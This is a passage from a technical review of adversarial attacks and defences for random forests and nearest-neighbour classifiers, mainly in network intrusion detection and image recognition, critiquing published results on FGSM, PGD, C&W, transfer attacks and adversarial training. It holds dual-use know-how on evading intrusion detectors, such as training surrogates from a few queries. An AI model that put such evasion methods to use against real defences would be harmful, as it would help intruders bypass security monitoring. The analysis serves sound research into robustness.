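| | NSL-KDD, nearest neighbours | Same | Same | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.0% |
| | UNSW-NB15, forest | Same | Same | 74.4% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| | UNSW-NB15, nearest neighbours | Same | Same | 66.3% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
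| | CICIDS2017, forest | Same | Same | 99.8% | 81.7% | 92.3% |
| | CICIDS2017, nearest neighbours | Same | Same | 99.3% | 84.3% | 90.1% |
| Ibraheem and colleagues | CICIDS2017, forest | Not stated | FGSM and PGD, budget not stated | Not separate | Not separate | 99.80% |
| Heydari and Nyarko | UNSW-NB15, forest | Not stated | PGD, 1% of range | 87% | 70% | Attack only |
| | Same | Same | PGD, 5% of range | 87% | 49% | Attack only |
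| | Same | Same | PGD, 15% of range | 87% | 46% | Attack only |
| Pacheco and Sun | UNSW-NB15, forest | Neural network | FGSM, default | – | −30 points | Attack only |
| | Same | Same | C&W, default | – | −32 points | Attack only |
| | Bot-IoT, forest | Same | FGSM, default | – | −52 points | Attack only |
| | Same | Same | C&W, default | – | −39 points | Attack only |

The forest that Heydari and Nyarko attacked kept 70% accuracy when the budget allowed changes of at most 1% of each feature's range, but it did no better than guessing at 5%. Readers can therefore learn little about a forest's robustness from a study that doesn't state its budget.

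### What high accuracy under attack means

Ibraheem and colleagues report 99.80% accuracy for their random forest and 81% for a neural network, and conclude that tree-based models resist adversarial attacks better. They don't specify in their methods section which model supplied the gradients. FGSM and PGD can't get a useful gradient from a forest, so they presumably used the network's gradients to generate the adversarial examples. If so, both models were tested on examples designed to fool the network.

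Haroon and Ali report that a forest also scores 99.80% on this dataset with no attack. The simplest explanation is that the altered records missed the forest's weak spots. The forest could still be vulnerable to other altered records, as the much lower accuracies of other forests in the table suggest.

In a similar comparison by Heydari and Nyarko, a budget of 1% reduced the network's accuracy from 79% to 50%, while the forest kept 70%. At 5%, the network scored 48% and the forest 49%. If the examples came from the network, as seems likely, the forest's advantage at the smaller budget may show only that some of them failed to transfer. The network was also a rather poor surrogate, eight points less accurate than the forest on unaltered records, but its examples were still enough to defeat the forest at 5%.

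On CICIDS2017, accuracy can fail to reveal a successful attack. In Haroon and Ali's experiments, a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, had 80.3% accuracy under attack but an F1 score of only 0.059. The F1 score for a class is high only if the model finds most of that class's records and raises few false alarms. Averaging it over all classes gives a rare type of attack as much weight as normal traffic.

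CICIDS2017 has 15 classes. If 80.3% of the records are normal, a classifier that labels everything normal has 80.3% accuracy. Its F1 score is 0.891 for the normal class and zero for the other 14, which averages 0.059. The naive Bayes model had exactly this accuracy and average F1 score, so it had evidently stopped detecting attacks. The forest's accuracy under adversarial attack was barely higher, at 81.7%, and its F1 score fell from 0.834 to 0.086, so it too was missing nearly every kind of attack. The 81% that Ibraheem and colleagues report for their network may have the same explanation, if their test set kept the usual mix of records.

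Nearest neighbours held up better in these tests. On NSL-KDD their accuracy was 77.8% with and without the attack, and on CICIDS2017 they kept an F1 score of 0.356. But FGSM followed the surrogate's gradient, not the positions of the stored records, so here too the adversarial examples may have been poorly targeted.

A preprint by Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, adds two attacks that query the target, ZOO and HopSkipJump. Its random forest remained stable on CICIDS2017 under both, and under FGSM and PGD examples from a separately trained surrogate. The ZOO result is weak evidence, because ZOO also missed the weaknesses that Square Attack found in Rajhans and Khawarev's boosted-tree model. HopSkipJump is a fairer test because it needs only the predicted labels, but its success depends on how many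 queries it can make and how large a change to the input still counts as a successful attack.

### Records that no real traffic could produce

Slightly changing every feature of a traffic record can make it invalid, unlike slightly changing every pixel of a photograph, because many traffic features are categories. A common way to encode a category is to use one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. If the columns stand for the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP, a TCP record has the values (1, 0, 0). FGSM with ε = 0.3 could change them to (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which matches no protocol.

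Pacheco and Sun encoded UNSW-NB15 in this way, which produced 206 columns. FGSM changed 162 of them in an average record and C&W changed 133, so both must have altered many category columns. JSMA changed only 22, and it lowered the network's accuracy by 34 points but the forest's by one, perhaps because it picked the features that had the most influence on the network.

Heydari and Nyarko instead gave each category a number. With 100 protocols in the list, a budget of 5% would let PGD move a record about five places, to an unrelated protocol or a fractional value between two protocols. They also list the attack-type column among the features they encoded. If that column remained an input, PGD could alter the answer itself. A follow-up on the same dataset, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), removed that column.

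Numerical features constrain one another too. A connection that sends 100 packets in two seconds has a rate of 50 packets per second. If an attack raises the recorded rate to 60 without changing the other two values, the record describes a connection that can't exist. The altered traffic must also still carry out the intrusion, which nobody can check from the features alone.

Invalid changes can make a forest look weaker than it is, if the attack succeeds only through changes that no real attacker could make. They can also make it look stronger, because a tree fitted to unaltered records usually splits a 0-or-1 column at 0.5. Moving the value from 1 to 0.7 then has no effect on the tree, although it changes the surrogate's score. A real attacker who switched protocol would change the value to 0, which crosses the split.

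Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi try to keep their altered records realistic. They rule out negative values, preserve certain relationships between features, and move implausible values back into a plausible range. These constraints make the test more relevant, but a record that satisfies them may still not match traffic that anyone could send.

A simpler approach is to change only the features an attacker controls. *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Haroon, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that altered three features by hand: the bytes exchanged, the duration and the number of packets. An attacker could raise all three by sending padding or waiting. The changes lowered the accuracy of a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network, and retraining on records altered this way improved it again. The other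 defence tested, removing vulnerable features, reduced the forest's accuracy from 99% to 97%.

### What retraining teaches the classifier

Invalid values also give a retrained model an easy shortcut. If the training set includes altered attack records with a protocol value of 0.7, labelled "attack", a tree can split at 0.5 and 0.85 and label everything between them an attack. It will catch every record with that value, but its treatment of real traffic, where the value is always 0 or 1, may not change.

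There is some evidence that gradient attacks leave recognisable traces in traffic records. Haroon summarises a 2020 study that trained separate detectors for adversarial records made from CICIDS2017 with FGSM, BIM, C&W and PGD. The random forest and nearest-neighbour detectors both reached an F1 score of 95%. Detecting adversarial records could be a useful defence against those attacks, but it differs from moving the classifier's boundary further from real records.

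Haroon and Ali's results show a similar sign. They combined a retrained tree, forest, nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression into an ensemble. On NSL-KDD, it correctly classified 98.6% of FGSM records but only 93% of unaltered ones. Altered records should be harder to classify, so the ensemble may have used the alteration as a clue, much as networks do in label leaking.

Another possible explanation is that test data leaked into training. Haroon and Ali made their adversarial records from the test set, and they don't describe a separate set for retraining. If they retrained on those records, the training data contained correctly labelled near-copies of the records used to test the models. A nearest-neighbour classifier would benefit most, because a record's PGD copy probably lies close to its FGSM copy.

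That would explain why nearest neighbours scored 97.0% on altered NSL-KDD records but 77.8% on the originals. It would also explain why retraining raised the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered records from 80% to 93% on NSL-KDD and from 73% to 85% on UNSW-NB15. Adversarial training more often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Retraining on UNSW-NB15 also restored only part of the forest's performance. Its accuracy recovered to 75.0%, slightly above the original level, but its F1 score, which had fallen from 0.465 to 0.134, recovered only to 0.301. The retrained forest was still much worse at detecting some classes than before the attack.

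Haroon and Ali rightly tested with an attack, FGSM, that they had left out of training. But FGSM, PGD and MIM all follow the signs of the gradient and used the same kind of surrogate here, so FGSM was fairly similar to the attacks used in retraining. In the earlier paper, Haroon compared two less similar attacks, FGSM and JSMA. Classifiers retrained on one of them did better against that attack, but their accuracy dropped against the other.

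Martins and colleagues reported a more favourable result in a 2019 study, which both papers summarise. They trained classifiers on three of four attacks (FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and C&W) and tested them on the fourth. They measured the AUC, which is 1 when a model's scores rank every attack record above every normal one and 0.5 when the ranking is random. The attacks lowered the AUC by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CICIDS2017 without retraining, and by 4% and 18% with it. The random forest's AUC fell by only 0.1% after retraining. So retraining can help against a somewhat different attack, at least when all the attacks rely on a network's gradients.

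A stricter test would build a new surrogate to imitate the retrained model and use it to attack that model. Haroon and Ali did not run this test on their retrained forest. When Papernot and colleagues ran it on Google's retrained classifier, they built the new surrogate with 6,400 queries, and its examples fooled the classifier every time.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* used in-loop training on a neural network, which reached 86.04% accuracy on unaltered UNSW-NB15 records and stayed above 80% under FGSM and PGD. The paper also attacked a forest, which did much worse, but didn't retrain it, so the results compare a defended network with an undefended forest.

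### The attacker who cannot see the model

The case for testing with transferred examples is that real attackers may have no better method. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi argue that deployed intrusion detectors rarely reveal more than their final decisions. An attacker who sees only those decisions can still train a surrogate on public traffic data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* also finds that many of the field's black-box attacks depend on transfer.

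Transfer is also easier in this setting than in many image tasks. According to the survey, adversarial examples often transfer between models, but rarely with the wrong label the attacker chose. This difficulty does not arise when a detector has only two labels, because it labels any misclassified attack record as normal.

This reasonably answers Carlini and colleagues' demand for white-box tests, provided that the claim stays equally narrow. A forest that withstands transferred examples offers some protection against an attacker who knows little and gets few tries. But an attacker who can see which traffic gets through is already receiving labels, and can use them to improve the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to build a surrogate whose adversarial examples fooled an Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time, though both models were logistic regressions, which made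 the attack easier.

An attacker who suspects that the target is a forest can train another forest as the surrogate, instead of a neural network, and use an attack designed for trees. A convincing transfer test would therefore try several kinds of surrogate, including forests, and report the lowest accuracy.

### A forest in place of a network's last layers

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a random forest's lack of a gradient to defend image classifiers. They trained an ordinary neural network, discarded its last layers, and trained a random forest on the output of the remaining layers. The network still extracts the features, but the forest makes the decision, so an attacker can't follow a gradient from the decision back to the pixels.

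To decide where to cut the network, they measured how strongly each layer amplifies a C&W perturbation. In AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the perturbation changed the fifth layer's output by 17% on average and the sixth layer's by 43%. They placed the forest before a jump like this. With 300 trees, the hybrid models were nearly as accurate as the originals on CIFAR-10: 82.7% versus 83.4% for AlexNet, and 90.6% versus 93.5% for VGG-16, a deeper network.

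These are the success rates of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the distance the Boundary attack needed. That attack starts from an image the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original, using only the predicted labels. It always ends with an adversarial example, so only the distance is informative.

| Attack | AlexNet | AlexNet with forest | VGG-16 | VGG-16 with forest |
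|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, directly on the model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C&W, transferred from the original network | – | 4.8% | – | 9.7% |
| ZOO | 89.7% | 5.4% | 86.8% | 3.6% |
| FGSM on a surrogate, ε = 0.03 | 19.2% | 19.8% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| FGSM on a surrogate, ε = 0.1 | 47.2% | 44.9% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Boundary attack, distance | 4.58 | 5.87 | 5.66 | 5.74 |

The forest stops C&W and ZOO, which need the model's gradient or an estimate of it. It barely affects FGSM examples made on a surrogate that imitates the model, even though the surrogates were only 40% to 46% accurate. The Boundary attack needed a somewhat larger change for AlexNet and about the same for VGG-16. On MNIST, the change it needed fell from 16.6 to 11.1, so the hybrid was easier to fool. The forest therefore seems to remove the gradient but leave most of the adversarial examples in place, which is gradient masking.

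The low transfer rates from the original network are weak evidence against this, because the test was lenient on the hybrid. Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the hybrid gave the specific wrong label the attack targeted. They also set C&W's confidence parameter κ to zero, although a higher κ makes examples transfer better, as it did against defensive distillation.

The forest's position also mattered more than its presence. When it replaced only the last layers, 36.9% of the transferred examples succeeded on AlexNet and 57.3% on VGG-16. The forest has no gradient in either position, but placing it earlier leaves less of the original network in the hybrid, which makes the original network a worse surrogate. Placing it earlier also reduced VGG-16's accuracy, from 93.6% with the forest near the end to 84.4% with the forest after the seventh activation layer.

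Ding and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a version of AlexNet in which the forest replaced only the final fully connected layers. Training the original network on C&W or PGD examples before adding the forest barely changed the transfer rate, from 32.8% to 33.5% and 33.9% respectively, though the attack then needed larger changes to the inputs. Training the forest itself on C&W examples halved the rate to 16.2% and barely affected ordinary accuracy. But the test again used C&W examples from the original network, so the forest may have learned to resist only examples from that source.

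## Nearest-neighbour classifiers: retrained on attacks, and compared with trained networks

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no parameters to adjust, so adversarial training can only change the points it stores. Retraining therefore takes little computation, but it can make the classifier worse, because each added point determines the predictions in the space around it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested retraining on one-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifiers and mostly got better results by deleting stored points than by adding adversarial examples. Other researchers left 1-NN unchanged and compared it with adversarially trained networks. It sometimes did better, although some of those results depend on an unusually large attack budget or a weak attack.

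### How added points can backfire

The two-point example in the first section showed that storing adversarial examples can roughly halve the robustness radius of a 1-NN classifier. The same happens with class A at 0 and class B at 1, where each point starts with a radius of 0.5. An attack that barely succeeds adds the two middle points:

| Position | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored label | A | B | A | B |

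The radius of each original point falls to 0.245.

If the classifier stored only the new A example at 0.51, the label would change at 0.755. The A point's radius would grow to 0.755, but the B point's would still fall to 0.245, so the increase for A would equal the decrease for B. When both classes get new examples, both radii shrink.

In this example, the added points reduce the radius only when the attack is strong enough to fool the classifier. With a budget of 0.3, the moved points land at 0.3 and 0.7, each still on its own side, and the label still changes at 0.5. With a budget r between 0.5 and 1, the radius falls to (1 − r)/2.

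A second round of attacks on the two original points would add a point at 0.255 labelled A and one at 0.745 labelled B. That brings the radius back up to about 0.37, which is still below 0.5.

### How robustness depends on k

A larger k might help, because a single stray point can't outvote its neighbours. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved two theorems about this, both for the limit as the number of stored points n goes to infinity.

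In the first theorem, k is fixed. If both labels have some chance of occurring at and around an input x, and this chance varies continuously, then the robustness radius at x shrinks to zero.

The proof places many tiny, non-overlapping balls close to x. With enough data, each ball contains k stored points. If the rarer label has a 10% chance everywhere and k is 3, the three points nearest the centre of a given ball all have the rarer label with probability 0.1%. Among 5,000 balls, this happens at least once with probability 99.3%. The centre of another ball will have three neighbours with the common label. So whatever label the classifier gives x, it gives a different label to some point very close by, and one such point is enough for an attack.

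Ordinary accuracy can stay high at the same time. If 10% of labels are random exceptions in this way, the accuracy of 1-NN approaches 82% as the data grow, while its radius approaches zero.

In the second theorem, k grows at least as fast as √(d·n·log n), where d is the number of features. The classifier then becomes as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each label at every point and picks the more likely one. With k this large, the neighbours' average label is close to the true probability around every point at once, including whichever point the attacker picks. For high accuracy alone, k can grow much more slowly, as long as it grows without limit and k/n goes to zero.

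For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours, before any constant factor. There are only about 6,000 images of each digit, so most of the neighbours would have to be images of other digits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri accept that such a large k is impractical, and they leave open whether robustness requires it.

Newer theoretical work also finds that robustness needs more smoothing than accuracy does. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies a classifier that divides the input space into a grid and fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell. If the label probability changes at a limited rate, the best cell width is at least of order √r for an attack of length r. Ignoring constants, an attack of length 0.01 requires cells at least 0.1 wide. When the task is to predict a number instead of a label, a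 width of order r is enough. The paper also shows that, at some attack strengths, a classifier with the best possible rate for ordinary accuracy can't have the best rate for robustness.

### Retraining 1-NN on two attacks

Since the required k is so large, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri kept k at 1 and deleted stored points that lay too close to the other class. They used two white-box attacks to compare this method with plain 1-NN and two retrained versions.

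The direct attack finds the closest stored point x′ with a different label from the input x, and moves x a distance r towards it:

> x + r · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖

The paper prints x − x′, which would move the input away from the other class. This is presumably a misprint for x′ − x.

The kernel attack uses a smooth surrogate in which every stored point votes with weight exp(−distance²/c). Nearby points count most, but the output changes gradually, so FGSM can use its gradient. For the two stored points at 0 and 1, with c = 0.1 as in two of the paper's three datasets, the surrogate is the logistic curve of steepness 20 from the first section. It has the same boundary as the 1-NN classifier, so an attack that crosses this boundary also changes the 1-NN prediction.

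ATNN, a retrained 1-NN, adds one adversarial example for each training point, made with the same attack later used for testing. ATNN-all adds one example per training point from every attack in the experiment, so with two white-box attacks it stores three times as many points as plain 1-NN. The attacker sees the changed training data and adapts the attack to the retrained model, which is a stricter test than most of the intrusion-detection studies ran.

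They used three datasets:

- Halfmoon, a synthetic set with two features, 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points.
- MNIST 1s and 7s, with 784 pixels, 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images.
- Abalone, where the task is to tell from seven physical measurements whether a sea snail is older than 10.5 years, with 500 training and 100 test points.

On Halfmoon and Abalone, deleting points gave higher accuracy than plain 1-NN, ATNN and ATNN-all at every attack radius. On MNIST, it did slightly worse than the others at small radii and better at large ones. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri attribute this to MNIST having few images for its number of pixels, whereas their theory assumes plenty of data.

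The tuning of each method's defence radius may also have contributed. This radius sets how far apart the remaining points must be or how far the added examples move. It was chosen to do best on validation data against the largest attack in the experiment, and this choice can easily reduce accuracy somewhat against small attacks.

Tuning also makes it harder to tell whether the added points made ATNN worse. In the example on the line, a budget of 0.3 changed nothing. If larger budgets hurt ATNN, tuning could select a small one, and ATNN would then behave much like plain 1-NN. The paper reports the results only as curves and mostly discusses the deletion method, so the experiment gives little support for retraining but doesn't show how much harm retraining can do.

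They also tried attackers who could only query the classifier. These attackers used the method of Papernot and colleagues to train a surrogate, either a kernel model or a neural network. Attacks built on either surrogate did less damage than the white-box attacks. Those built on the kernel model did more damage than those built on the neural network, as one would expect, since the kernel model also works by distance. This is another reason to doubt the nearest-neighbour accuracies in the intrusion-detection studies, which relied on neural surrogates.

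### The exact distance to the boundary

The direct attack can move an input further than necessary to cross the boundary. Suppose a classifier stores an A point at (0, 0) and a B point at (2, 0), so that its boundary is the vertical line through 1. For an input at (0.5, 3), the shortest way across is straight to the right, a distance of 0.5. The direct attack heads diagonally down towards the B point and crosses the boundary after a distance of 1.12. The difference grows without limit as the input moves further up.

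Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed how to find the shortest change exactly. For each stored point xⱼ with a wrong label, they look for the smallest δ that brings the input z at least as close to xⱼ as to every stored point xᵢ of the true class:

> minimise ‖δ‖² subject to ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every such i

Expanding the squares cancels the ‖z + δ‖² terms and leaves constraints that are linear in δ. The resulting problem is solvable in polynomial time, unlike the corresponding problem for neural networks or tree ensembles. For each MNIST test digit, about 54,000 stored images have a different label, but quick distance checks rule out nearly all of them, leaving an average of 2.5 problems to solve.

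They compared the exact answer with several attacks on 100 test images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. These are the average L2 changes needed:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Attack on a smooth surrogate | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Direct attack | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Direct attack, best of ten target points | 1.76 | 1.41 |

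The direct attack therefore overstated the average radius by 24% on MNIST and 28% on Fashion-MNIST, and trying ten target points reduced the error only a little. The accuracies that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri measured are probably somewhat too high for the same reason. The direct attack was the stronger of the two in their experiments but the weaker here. FGSM may explain the difference, since it changes every pixel by the same amount and so wastes much of an L2 budget.

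The same method works for the L-infinity norm. With a budget of 0.1, 1-NN classified 72.9% of MNIST digits correctly under every allowed change, while an ordinary convolutional network classified only 18.3% correctly under attack. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was much smaller, at 21.8% against 18.2%. Plain 1-NN was thus more robust than an undefended network in these tests. But the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 89.3% of MNIST digits correctly under their strongest PGD test, which used a budget three times as large, 0.3.

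### Giving nearest neighbours a gradient

The exact method gets much slower for larger k, because an attacker can win the vote with many different combinations of neighbours. Several researchers have therefore looked for smooth approximations that let them search for attacks with gradient descent.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier counts votes only from the k stored points closest to the input. To attack it with gradients, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this cut-off with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. Suppose the k-th neighbour is 5.0 away and a point of the wrong class is 5.2 away. Under the hard cut-off, that point has no vote, and moving the input to reduce its distance to 5.1 changes nothing. With the sigmoid and their steepness setting of 4, the same move lowers the quantity the attack minimises from 0.69 to 0.60, so the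 attack has a gradient to follow. The attack applies this to a group of nearby wrong-class points at once.

On MNIST, this attack cut a k-nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 9.9%, but the average change to the input was large, at 6.57. A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, fixed two weaknesses. The original attack set its target points and cut-off distance only at the start, although both become outdated as the input changes. The new attack keeps updating them. It also tries several starting points, including stored images from the wrong class.

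The gradient attack was tested on 3s and 5s against the region search of Yang and colleagues, which is exact for k = 1. For k = 1, the search found an average change of 2.48 in 30 hours, and the gradient attack found 2.75 in five minutes. For k = 5, the search has to skip most combinations of neighbours, and the gradient attack found a smaller average change, 3.09 in five minutes compared with 3.25 in 44 hours.

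The better attack changed the verdict on nearest neighbours as a defence. Some of the classifiers they attacked run the neighbour search on a neural network's internal signals instead of on pixels. Deep kNN does this at every layer and adds up the votes. A simpler design, from *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), uses one layer of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. These are the average L2 changes the two attacks needed on MNIST:

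| Classifier | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on pixels, k = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN, ordinary network | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained network | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| One layer, ordinary network | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| One layer, adversarially trained network | 2.93 | 2.30 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack had to change an input by 2.83 to fool an adversarially trained network used on its own. Two of the nearest-neighbour classifiers looked more robust than that network under the older attack, but none did under the newer one.

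From the table, adversarial training also appears to work better on the underlying network than as a source of extra stored points. Training the network on PGD examples made both designs harder to fool, but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The neighbour search then benefits from features that change less under attack.

*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) obtains a gradient in a different way, by training a small network to imitate the votes of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. FGSM and BIM then use the network's gradients. The network learns the split of the votes as well as the winning label, because a 6–4 vote is much easier to overturn than a 10–0 one.

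Their classifier also works on a network's internal signals, so attacking that network alone greatly reduced its accuracy. On MNIST, FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.0% to 44.5% without imitating the votes and to 15.3% when it imitated them. BIM cut it to 2.1% without the imitation and 1.0% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, the imitation made BIM slightly weaker, leaving 7.5% accuracy instead of 5.8%. Imitating the votes therefore mainly helps a weak attack, since BIM can defeat this kind of classifier by attacking the network alone.

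These attacks leave it unclear how much a larger k helps in practice. For 8s and 0s, Wang, Liu and colleagues also computed distances within which no attack can succeed. These averaged 2.27 for k = 1 and 2.18 for k = 9, while the smallest successful changes they found averaged 2.49 and 3.79. The true average of the smallest successful change for k = 9 could be anywhere between 2.18 and 3.79.

### A guarantee from the margin

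Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, start from a simple guarantee for 1-NN. Let d₀ be the distance from an input to the closest stored point of the correct class, and d₁ the distance to the closest stored point of any other class. If d₁ is larger, no L2 change v shorter than half the difference can alter the label. The proof uses the triangle inequality:

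> distance to the correct class after the change ≤ d₀ + ‖v‖
>
> distance to any other class after the change ≥ d₁ − ‖v‖
>
> the second minus the first ≥ (d₁ − d₀) − 2‖v‖ > 0

If the nearest image of the correct class is 8 away and the nearest image of any other class is 10 away, any change shorter than 1 leaves the correct class closer, so the label does not change.

This guarantee often understates the distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with an input at (0.5, 3), the two distances are 3.04 and 3.35, so the theorem guarantees 0.16, although the boundary is 0.5 away. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a tighter bound that also needs only distances between points. For each wrong-class point, it uses the distance from the input to the plane halfway between that point and a point of the correct class. This bound gives 0.5 in the example, and on MNIST it averaged 1.37, close to the exact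 value of 1.49.

For a training image, d₀ is zero because the classifier stores the image. So if the two classes are at least D apart, 1-NN is robust to perturbations of up to D/2 on its whole training set. It is equally robust on new images only in the limit of unlimited data, when every new image has a stored neighbour of its own class very close to it.

### 1-NN against TRADES on pairs of classes

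Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with TRADES, which trains a network to keep its output stable under attack. They took every pair of classes, such as dogs and frogs, within CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, for 135 two-class tasks, 45 per dataset. The networks were ResNet-18s. For each CIFAR-10 pair, they tried 600 settings of TRADES and kept the one with the highest accuracy under L-infinity attack. They also ran TRADES with its recommended settings.

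Training TRADES on one CIFAR-10 pair took about two hours. Preparing the stored images for 1-NN took a third of a second.

The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two. The L2 budget was 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the others. These are average accuracies on test images:

| Dataset | Classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
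| | TRADES, tuned for each pair | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| | TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| | TRADES, trained in both norms | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| | TRADES, tuned | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| | TRADES, tuned | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

Tuned TRADES was more robust than 1-NN on all three datasets against attacks in the norm it was trained on, and on CIFAR-10 it was also far more accurate on unaltered images. Under L2 attacks, 1-NN was more robust by a wide margin. Hagai and Weiss average the results for the two norms, which puts 1-NN ahead on CIFAR-10 by 55.8% to 50.6%, and conclude that adversarial training still produces less robust classifiers than 1-NN.

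A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer gets 50% right on a balanced pair of classes, and no attack can lower that. On CIFAR-10, 1-NN beat this baseline by only three points under L2 attack, and by less than six points on the average of both norms. TRADES failed under L2 attack, scoring well below 50%, but 1-NN's 53.0% is hardly evidence that it is a good robust classifier.

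The ordinary networks in the study also had odd results. On CIFAR-10 pairs, they classified 86.0% of unaltered images correctly, less than any version of TRADES, although adversarial training usually lowers this figure. Their accuracy under the L-infinity attack was 32.5%, while the ordinary ten-class network on RobustBench has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. So the ordinary networks may have been poorly trained, and the attack, a single form of Auto-PGD, may have missed many adversarial examples. If it missed some for TRADES too, 1-NN would compare better with TRADES than the table suggests.

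Hagai and Weiss then compared 1-NN with 69 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, including some trained on tens of millions of generated images. 1-NN did better than almost all of them under the L2 attack, and also under the L-infinity attack on training images, though the latter is an easy test for a classifier that stores those images. On pairs of classes, the accuracy of 1-NN under L2 attack was 100% on training images and 53.0% on new ones.

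They don't recommend 1-NN on pixels for classifying images, because its ordinary accuracy is too low. They suggest using 1-NN on better features, as the deep nearest-neighbour designs do.

### How different the L2 attack is

The L2 budget allows many changes that exceed the L-infinity limit used in training, though Hagai and Weiss describe the L2 changes as "only slightly different" from those the networks trained on. They set the budget at 1.74, the length of a change that moves every pixel value by the full 8/255. This is the smallest L2 budget that allows every change the L-infinity attacker could make. It also lets the attacker change 100 values by 0.17 each, over five times the L-infinity limit, or change three values from 0 to 1. The set of allowed changes has about 10^966 times the volume of the L-infinity set. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of 1.74.

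Hagai and Weiss checked that images altered this much look almost the same to people, so a network that misclassifies them still has a real weakness. But all 69 networks had trained against the smaller set of changes. The comparison left out networks trained against L2 changes, which would better show whether adversarial training itself is at fault.

A network can also be as robust as possible in one norm and still be fragile in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved this for two classes on concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 3, the best boundary for L2 runs halfway between the spheres, at a distance of 1 from each. In 100 dimensions, the best boundary for L-infinity comes within an L2 distance of 0.26 of the inner sphere, and this distance shrinks as dimensions are added. Because no single boundary can be the best for both norms,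 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reject the common explanation that L-infinity training merely overfits.

Hagai and Weiss also found that training against both L2 and L-infinity attacks didn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under L2 attack by less than one percentage point over tuned TRADES. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy under the L-infinity attack from 97.1% to 5.8%, perhaps because an L2 budget of 8.4 is too large to train on.

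### An impossible MNIST score

The MNIST accuracies for 1-NN, 85.4% under the L2 attack and 79.4% under the L-infinity attack, can't both be right if they are exact and come from the same digits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.3 gives an L2 length of √784 × 0.3 = 8.4, so the L2 test allows every change that the L-infinity test allows. Any digit that fails the L-infinity test must therefore also fail the L2 test, so the L2 accuracy can't be higher.

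Hagai and Weiss say they can calculate the robust accuracy of 1-NN exactly. Either the search for L2 examples missed some, or the two columns come from different samples of 100 digits. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the L2 score is lower, as expected.

Other measurements make the 85.4% even harder to believe. For 3s and 5s, Sitawarin and Wagner report an exact average radius of 2.48. With that average, at most 30% of the digits can have a radius of 8.4 or more, even if all the others have a radius of zero. The attack of Wang, Liu and colleagues on 8s and 0s gives the same limit. These are only two of the 45 pairs and the training sets may differ, but both limits are far below the reported average of 85.4%.

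It is also doubtful that a classifier should give an image the same label after such a large change. Sitawarin and Wagner found in tests on deep kNN that changes of about 3.4 to 4.0 were clearly visible and contained features of the target digit. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, the altered digits began to look like the wrong class. Most people would read one of them as an 8, but an adversarially trained network still classified it as a 0, with 91% confidence.

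### Overlapping and separated classes

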